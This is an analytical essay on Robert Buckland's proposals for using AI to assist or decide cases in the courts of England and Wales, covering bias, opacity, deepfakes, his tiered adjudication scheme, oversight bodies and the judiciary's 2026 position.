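Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows the damage one bad assumption can do, even without AI, when it is applied on a large scale before anyone with authority stops it. The government's software looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights on benefits. People then had to prove that they did not owe the money.

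The third source is deliberate misuse. In North Macedonia, a system introduced in 2010 was supposed to assign cases to judges at random, but a court president bypassed it and chose the judges for politically sensitive cases himself. A court later found him guilty. Buckland feared that governments could steer AI judges in the same way while pointing to the software's apparent neutrality. Rich litigants might also copy a court's program and try out arguments on it until one worked.

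The last source is how people use the tool. Judges may defer to a recommendation too readily or ignore it out of stubbornness, and Buckland wanted courts to find out which happens before they relied on AI more. He offered no evidence of how often either occurs. This is probably the most important of the four sources for a tool that advises judges, since a human check does little if the judge nearly always agrees with the recommendation.

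### Loomis and the problem of opacity

A defendant who suspects bias has to find out how the system reached its output. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), COMPAS rated a Wisconsin man as high risk, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. He appealed because Northpointe, its maker, kept the system's methods secret, so he could not examine the score used against him.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that the judge had not violated the defendant's right to due process. Its reasoning depended partly on the condition that the score must not decide the sentence. A concurring justice added that judges should state on the record how they considered such tools, including their limits. That is sensible, but outsiders can't easily tell how much a "high risk" label influenced a judge who had seen it.

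Secrecy was the main obstacle for Loomis. Buckland, following Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), described two more kinds of opacity that would remain even if companies published everything. The first is that most judges, lawyers and defendants lack the technical knowledge to understand the code. The second is a mismatch between human and machine reasoning. A deep neural network, a program that passes data through many layers of simple calculations, may give an accurate answer without reasons that even an expert could follow.

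"Explainable AI" is meant to address this mismatch. One method, LIME, makes small changes to the input and records how the output changes. Buckland noted that its explanations can be inconsistent. Another, SHAP, estimates how much each factor contributed to the result. It is more consistent, but slow in complex cases and hard for non-experts to follow.

Buckland accepted that human judges can be opaque too. In Swindon he had quoted the eighteenth-century judge Lord Mansfield's advice to a soldier about to dispense justice in a colony: "Decide promptly, but never give any reasons." But he argued in the 2023 paper that human judges work in public, and people can challenge their decisions and get them reviewed more easily.

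That argument is a good defence of an open court with a written judgment and a right of appeal, but it is much weaker for a jury, which gives no reasons, or for a magistrate working through papers in private. It also depends on how courts operate rather than on anything unique to human minds. A court could publish an AI's decisions and allow appeals against them, though the decisions would still need reasons that a higher court could test.

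### Deepfakes and the "liar's dividend"

AI also threatens courts because people can use it to fake evidence. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to seem genuine. Buckland's British example is a 2019 custody case in which a woman said her husband was violent and produced a recording in which he seemed to threaten her. Experts examined its metadata, the file's record of how and when it was made, and found that she had altered it using ordinary software and online tutorials.

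In 2023 Buckland called the recording a "cheapfake", meaning a crude edit, but in 2025 he said it was made with deepfake technology. Either way, an amateur had produced false evidence convincing enough to need expert analysis.

The opposite danger is that people dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend", because the more the public knows about deepfakes, the easier it is for a liar to cast doubt on a true recording. Joshua Doolin tried to benefit from such doubt when he was on trial over the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. He cited a doctored video of the politician Nancy Pelosi and argued that the court should exclude videos from the internet because nobody could show who had handled them. Prosecutors replied that circumstantial evidence supported the footage and that his doubts affected only how much weight it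 deserved. Doolin's argument failed, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

Existing methods worked in both cases, so neither shows that courts have lost control. Buckland was concerned about the next few years. Fakes were becoming better and cheaper to make, while the number of experts who could identify them was not growing as fast. Detection software would always lag behind the newest fakes, and a judge might not be able to explain the software's findings.

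By 2025 he wanted new criminal offences for using harmful fakes in court and a duty on lawyers to check their evidence. He was also open to using a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, to log who had handled each file. Such a log can show that nobody has changed a file since it was logged, but it would not have exposed the custody recording if the woman had altered it before logging it.

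### What changed by 2025

Buckland is far more impatient in his second paper, *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System* (2025). He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual tasks, will arrive within a decade. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text after training on huge amounts of it. Buckland says that courts should no longer let the current faults of these models set the pace of change, and the fault he names is "hallucination", when a model presents something false as fact.

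Buckland knew that hallucination was a serious fault. The same paper describes New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. It also cites a 2024 Stanford study of specialist legal research tools. Buckland says the study found hallucinations about 18% of the time, but the rates it reported ranged from 17% to 33% depending on the tool, so his figure fits only the better ones.

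In October 2025 Buckland defended his position in *The Future of AI in the Justice System*, a lecture at the Inner Temple. He compared people who draw confident conclusions from today's hallucinations to Casaubon, the scholar in George Eliot's *Middlemarch* whose life's work was already out of date. His warning is good advice for anyone planning the courts of the 2030s, and his ten-year assumption looks less bold now that Susskind expects AI to need no human supervision for most legal work by the early 2030s. But a court that buys software this year gets its current error rate, which matters to defendants who cannot wait for the next version.

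Buckland's position shifted in emphasis as much as in principle. He told the Inner Temple that his first paper had concluded that AI should assist human judges, not replace them. In the paper's conclusion he is more cautious, only listing the risks and promising a way forward. In a 2025 paper he accepted full automation for the most routine cases. Yet in an annex to that paper, he and William Rees of the technology company Palantir wrote that letting AI make any decision that might affect a case's outcome would defeat the purpose of the justice system. The annex is about criminal courts, but some of the cases he would automate are also criminal, and he does not reconcile the two positions.

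### "Devolve and forget"

Buckland's greatest fear in 2025 is a habit he calls "devolve and forget", which means handing work to a system and then failing to supervise it. One of his two examples is the Post Office scandal. Horizon, an accounting system from the late 1990s, had faults that made money appear to be missing from local branches run by sub-postmasters. The Post Office insisted that the software was sound, and courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting. Parliament quashed the convictions in 2024.

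Horizon produced evidence but did not decide any cases, and it was not AI. The courts accepted its evidence without making anyone show that the software worked. Buckland asks why suitable experts never examined the system properly. The scandal complicates his warning about deepfakes, because the courts' mistake was to trust a digital record too much.

His other example is the Single Justice Procedure, which Parliament created in 2015 for offences such as speeding and not paying for a television licence. The accused receives a notice by post and has 21 days to respond. If they plead guilty or do not reply, the case goes to a single magistrate, who has a legal adviser. The procedure received 3,102,392 cases between April 2019 and September 2023, or more than 57,000 a month.

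Journalists at the Evening Standard found that the procedure had led to a pensioner with Alzheimer's disease being prosecuted over £3.34 owed to the vehicle licensing agency. Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, said it was "tilted against fairness" and complained that prosecutors routinely did not read letters in which defendants explained their difficulties.

Buckland calls the procedure automated and blames its failures on the people operating it. But a magistrate decides every case, as his own description shows, and only about a fifth of the cases came through the digital service. "Automated" is a much better description of the automatic online convictions in his 2021 bill. In the Inner Temple lecture he acknowledged that the procedure "has retained human oversight until now" and that injustices had still occurred.

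This makes it an awkward example for him. It is little evidence about machines, but it shows that human oversight can fail when one person has to get through many cases with nobody watching. The procedure also operated throughout his time as Lord Chancellor, which covered nearly half the period in his figures. He does not mention the overlap in the paper or the lecture, although he was then the minister best placed to ask whether anyone was reading the letters.

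## What rules does he propose for AI in the courts?

In his second Harvard paper, Buckland predicts that people will increasingly take private disputes to cheap, fast services outside the courts, many of them automated. If those cases left the courts, judges would have fewer chances to develop the law in public judgments. He wants state courts to use AI widely too, and to stand out by guaranteeing fairness and independence. He recommends that England and Wales start with a pilot on minor, high-volume cases in a few places, but he reports no test of the scheme.

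### Six rules

The rules cover AI adjudication, meaning that an AI system decides a legal case, with or without a human judge's review. In plain words, they are:

1. The system must recognise cases it cannot handle reliably and pass them to a person ("algorithmic humility").
2. At first, AI handles only the cases of people who choose it, after they have learned how it works and how to appeal to a human judge ("opt-in consent").
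3. The system must flag patterns across cases, such as a jump in speeding tickets at one spot that may come from a faulty camera ("contextual sensitivity").
4. People remain responsible for the system. They audit it, review random samples of its decisions and hear appeals ("continuous human oversight").
5. The system must explain its decisions in language that a defendant can understand and use to challenge them ("ethical transparency").
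6. The system may improve with feedback, but a panel of legal experts must approve any significant change after testing ("adaptive learning").

The rule on patterns would give courts a way to spot problems that recur across cases, which they mostly lack. A magistrate looking at one speeding ticket cannot know about 300 others from the same camera. A similar check might have led someone to question Horizon sooner, since so many prosecutions of sub-postmasters relied on it.

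Algorithmic humility is much harder to achieve. Buckland imagines a Mr Johnson, who drove after drinking because his wife was dangerously ill and the hospital was very near. Words such as "emergency" or "hospital" in his statement should send the case to a human. But a keyword filter would miss a man who wrote only that his wife could not breathe, and it would flag every driver who mentioned working at a hospital. A modern language model would do better, but it could still be wrong without indicating any uncertainty.

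Random sampling is a partial remedy. Suppose AI decides 10,000 small claims a month and gets 2% of them wrong. Judges who reviewed 100 at random would expect to find about two of the 200 mistakes. Over several months they would learn how often the system makes mistakes, but nearly all the people affected would still need to appeal.

### Four tiers and a parking fine

Lawyers, helped by AI tools, would sort cases into four tiers.

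| Tier | Who decides | Buckland's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A human | Serious crime, constitutional challenges, cases involving children or people with mental health problems |
| 1 | A human, with AI research and analysis | Moderate crime, larger civil claims, unfair dismissal |
| 2 | AI, with human oversight | Minor traffic cases, small claims |
| 3 | AI alone, with a right to human review | Uncontested parking fines, automatic statutory penalties |

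Sorting cases by hand need not be very expensive. About 57,000 cases enter the Single Justice Procedure each month. At five minutes each, sorting them would take about 4,800 hours, the work of some 30 full-time lawyers.

Two of Buckland's examples, combined, show how a case could move between tiers. A driver gets a £60 parking fine. If she accepts it, software processes it in Tier 3. If she contests it because the signs were unclear, especially to people with poor eyesight, the case belongs in Tier 2. A program that checked only where she had parked would not address her objection, so the system should flag the case for human review. If her statement also suggests a mental health problem, the system must send the case straight to Tier 0, where a human decides it. Buckland is right not to let the size of the fine determine how much human attention the case gets.

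This works only if the driver replies in writing. If she is too ill to open the letter, the fine looks uncontested and the system has no statement to read. As Buckland told the Inner Temple, the Single Justice Procedure has already left some innocent people unaware of their convictions. His opt-in rule would help if courts applied it strictly, because someone who has not replied has not consented. But he requires consent only in the "initial stages" and does not explain how Tier 3 should handle cases where the person has not replied. It would be safer to keep these cases out of Tier 3 until someone has checked on the person.

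Buckland expects critics to complain of two-tier justice, with "real" justice for serious cases and an automated version for minor ones. He replies that humans would oversee every tier, that appeals would be easy and that judges would have more time for difficult cases. The last point is fair, but a right of appeal is most useful to people who can spot a mistake and have the energy to challenge it. Consent may also mean little to someone who cannot wait months for a human hearing.

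### Explaining a sentence

Buckland wants separate programs, which he calls "Legal AI Explainers", to turn an AI system's output into legal reasons. In his example, a defendant has admitted possessing five grams of cocaine with intent to supply it. The defendant played a lesser role, for which the sentencing guideline starts at 18 months in prison and allows anything from a community sentence to three years. The figure falls to 15 months because he has no previous convictions and has taken steps towards rehabilitation. He gets a third off for pleading guilty at the earliest opportunity, leaving 10 months. The sentence is suspended for two years, so he stays out of prison unless he reoffends or breaks its conditions in that time.

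The defendant could check most of these steps. But the explanation does not show why his good record and rehabilitation are worth three months and not six, or why his sentence should be suspended at all, and these are the points where a judge has the most discretion. The example also opens by calling the result a "24-month suspended sentence", which confuses the period of suspension with the length of the sentence. This is only a drafting slip in the paper, but a fluent explanation could easily hide the same mistake in court.

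The explainer could also produce a tidy legal argument for a result that the main program reached in some other way. Buckland suggests highlighting the parts of the file that influenced the result most, or describing how the result would change if one fact were different. The second method is easier to test, because someone can change that fact, run the main program again and compare the answers.

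### Gaming and "Calibrated Transparency"

Buckland worries that lawyers who understood the formula would exploit it, much as companies adjust their websites to climb Google's rankings. If a program favoured people with jobs and community ties, lawyers might tell clients to find short-term work just before trial. If it rewarded remorse, a coached apology might pass for a real one, and defendants who maintained their innocence would lose out.

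But lawyers already know much of the formula, because the sentencing guidelines are public. If a defendant finds steady work because courts value it, that is what the courts hoped for. If a defendant lies about having a job, the court can have someone ring the employer to check.

Buckland proposes "Calibrated Transparency". Judges and lawyers would get detailed explanations, while defendants and the public would get simpler ones. Courts would regularly change the system's weights and thresholds, look at behaviour over a longer period and train lawyers not to game the system. Human judges would give their own reasons, especially when they disagreed with the AI.

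Looking at a longer period is sensible because two years of work are harder to fake than two weeks. The separate explanations would do little to prevent gaming, because Buckland would publish all of them. Asking judges for reasons "especially" when they disagree also makes agreement the easier choice, though he fears that judges will defer to AI too much.

Changing the weights is harder to justify. Suppose a steady job takes three months off a sentence in March but only one month off in April, because the court wants to stop lawyers from predicting its sentences. Two people with the same history who committed the same offence would get different sentences, although the law had not changed. Sentencing guidelines change too, but publicly and for reasons to do with sentencing. A court could properly change a weight to correct an error, but not to make itself unpredictable. Changing the weights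 would also be difficult in practice, because Buckland would adapt general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, which have no separate setting for employment that a court could turn up or down.

He also suggests that explanations might need small random variations, so that nobody could work out the exact formula. The idea comes from differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to statistics to protect the people in the data. Researchers can accept the noise because they want totals, but a defendant wants the true reasons for his own sentence. If rehabilitation took three months off that sentence but his explanation puts it at two, he may appeal against a decision that nobody made. Altering explanations in this way conflicts with Buckland's own fifth rule. He left the idea out when he summarised the scheme at the Inner Temple, and courts should not adopt it.

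### Who would supervise the systems?

Buckland proposes a joint board of judges, lawyers and technologists to review AI systems in the courts of England and Wales. Data ethics boards would examine the data behind the systems and commission research to fill gaps in it. An AI Justice Impact Unit, independent or inside a government department, would study how AI decisions affect different groups.

He illustrates the unit's work with an imaginary bail system. After six months, courts are detaining fewer people before trial and their decisions are more consistent. But the improvement has gone mainly to defendants from affluent areas, because the system favours people with steady jobs and fixed addresses. The overall figures would not show this. The unit would interview defendants and lawyers as well as analysing data, and could recommend support for people who lacked a job or a home. Such work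 seems badly needed, as a review described in Scott Jones's *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (2026) found that the justice system measures AI by its efficiency rather than by whether it helps people with their legal problems.

These bodies are part of Buckland's reply to the objection that AI will inherit bias from old cases. He also wants a second AI program to monitor for bias continuously. If bail recommendations became harsher for one postcode, the second program would test whether changing only the postcode changed the result. He does not settle how much bias is too much. He considers the American "four-fifths rule" for employment, which treats a ratio below 80% between two groups' success rates as possible evidence of unfairness. If 50% of one group got bail and 38% of another, the ratio would be 76%. He doubts this rule is enough for courts. His own standard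 is a level of bias that society accepts and that clearly improves on human decisions, but he does not put a number on it.

The second program would also correct the main system automatically. Buckland wants these corrections to be small and logged, but many small ones could add up to the kind of significant change that his sixth rule requires experts to approve first. More seriously, he gives none of the bodies an express power to switch a system off. He also asks who should appoint the members of the ethics boards, but doesn't answer.

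### The submission with Palantir

The paper's first annex, a submission to Sir Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts, is more practical. Buckland wrote it with Palantir's William Rees, a former barrister. They propose AI assistants for the routine work around a case. One would read documents as they arrived in the Crown Court's digital system, spot breaches of rules and deadlines, and chase whoever was responsible. Others would draft orders for judges to edit, check that the necessary people were coming to court, and draft indictments, the formal documents that set out charges in the Crown Court.

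This is probably Buckland's most useful proposal for reducing the court backlog, because missed deadlines cause delay and people can check most of the output. Two of the assistants need more caution. They would help prosecutors choose charges and help magistrates decide whether to send a case to the Crown Court. A human would still decide, but these choices affect the sentence a defendant faces and whether they get a jury.

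Buckland and Rees estimate that the assistants could start saving time within about 12 weeks, but they cite no trial in a court. Their examples come from unnamed hospitals and government agencies, and they invite readers to contact them for details too sensitive to publish. The submission discloses Rees's job and states that Buckland had no affiliation with Palantir. But Palantir sells this kind of technology, so the 12-week figure is best read as a supplier's estimate.

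### Professional standards or legislation?

The second annex is a lecture on AI regulation that Buckland gave for DAC Beachcroft in January 2025. He thought courts would wait a long time for rules if they relied on governments. President Trump had just revoked his predecessor's order on AI, and Buckland doubted that a United Nations advisory body would have much influence. The EU's AI Act classes justice as a high-risk use, but Britain had left the EU. The British government expected existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. Buckland thought this was the quickest route, although regulators might scrutinise too little or neglect innovation.

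He also had a constitutional reason for wanting the legal sector to set its own standards. Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". Buckland rejected that kind of control. He thought courts would still need to be strict about the legal information in their systems, but that independent judges and lawyers should make those decisions instead of governments. This is a strong argument, since the state is a party to so many cases, but it fits poorly with his Inner Temple lecture, in which he asked the government's new justice AI unit to take up all his suggestions.

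Some of Buckland's proposals need legislation as well as professional standards. Only Parliament can create his proposed offences for using deepfakes in court, and ministers needed an Act to introduce automatic online convictions. Legislation would also let the public decide whether machines should judge them. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice), argued for this in a speech that the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026) published in May. He said people should give up their right to a human judge's decision only with informed consent, and only after careful debate and a change in the law. Buckland's opt-in rule provides for consent but doesn't require that debate.

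Court rules are quicker to make than Acts and bind people more firmly than guidance. Lord Briggs, a Supreme Court justice, also spoke in May 2026 and wanted procedural rules for AI to be written in advance, according to Burges Salmon's *AI and the civil justice system*. Briggs (2026) recalled once urging the same for online courts, with a committee thinking through the rules before the technology arrived. The Law Society of England and Wales, which represents solicitors, wanted regulators and the government to set clear rules on using AI to prepare court documents, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British solicitors want 'clear' set of AI rules* (2026).

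It is probably best for Parliament to decide whether AI may judge cases at all, and for judges and lawyers to supervise the systems day to day. The most persuasive part of Buckland's argument is that this would keep ministers away from individual decisions.

### Claims written with AI

People who go to court without a lawyer, known as litigants in person, can now ask a chatbot to turn a grievance into a formal claim, witness statements and a list of past cases. In September 2026 Buckland told a conference on legal costs that the price of a lawyer used to limit how much people filed. AI has removed that limit, but the other side still has to pay someone to read the filings, as So reported in *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (2026). If a document that cost nothing to write takes a solicitor five hours to answer at £250 an hour, the opponent pays £1,250.

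Buckland wanted judges to respond with costs orders, which make one party pay another's legal expenses. Part 44 of the Civil Procedure Rules already lets judges do this for unreasonable conduct, so he saw no need for special rules on AI. He thought courts should tell litigants at the start that they may use AI, but must check the facts and the cases they cite and leave out irrelevant or repetitive material. Courts should also warn them that they may have to pay for any unreasonable expense they cause.

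He distinguished between uninformed and irresponsible use of AI. Someone who honestly believes a chatbot's account of the law may need some education, but it is much worse to keep relying on a case after being told that it does not exist. He was stricter with lawyers, who in his view are responsible for whatever they put before a court. The High Court had taken a similar view in June 2025 when it considered two lawyers who cited fictitious cases. The possible sanctions it listed included costs orders and referral to a regulator, according to the New Law Journal (2025).

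An early warning makes a later penalty fairer. But a costs order does little to deter someone with no money, and it comes after the opponent has had to read the claim. The Law Gazette reported that Lord Thomas, the former Lord Chief Justice, thought court fees should be reconsidered because such claims are "cost-free" for litigants in person. Higher fees would also keep out poor people with good claims.

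AI can also improve what litigants in person file. Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, told peers that many judges found AI-assisted submissions shorter and easier to digest than unaided ones, according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). Judges probably see both good and bad AI-assisted filings, which supports Buckland's decision to target conduct instead of the technology. His approach will be tested most in small claims, where Briggs expects a "tsunami" of AI-assisted cases and judges rarely make the loser pay the winner's legal fees unless someone has behaved unreasonably.

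The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, went further in October 2026 and recommended that people declare any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). It makes sense to treat witness statements differently from legal arguments, because a judge needs to know whether the words are the witness's own.

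### What the courts have adopted

The same month, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary set out its own approach in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Scottish Legal News reported that the statement allows AI to support judges, but not to determine the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The statement is compatible with Buckland's Tiers 0 and 1 but rules out Tiers 2 and 3 for judicial decisions. It is much closer to the Palantir submission, in which he and Rees also insisted that humans decide.

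The judiciary has tested AI on tasks such as summarising, transcribing and building chronologies. A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI must assess each new product or use before it can proceed. Buckland's joint board would have a wider membership, but he did not give it as clear a power to block a system.

The government is pressing for faster progress. In September the minister Sarah Sackman warned against letting City law firms get ahead while the courts remained "stuck in the analogue age", as Rose reported in *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* (2026). AI assistants for the Crown Court, announced in June 2026, also came after Buckland and Rees had proposed theirs, but this timing is not evidence that he influenced either policy. The judiciary had issued its first AI guidance in December 2023, well before he published his scheme.

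The biggest practical difference is how much humans must check. The statement, as quoted by Rose (2026) in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. A judge who checks a summary against all 500 pages behind it will save little time, and one who only skims it will miss errors. Checking random samples, as Buckland proposes for Tiers 2 and 3, would take far less time, but most mistakes would stand unless the people affected noticed them and appealed.
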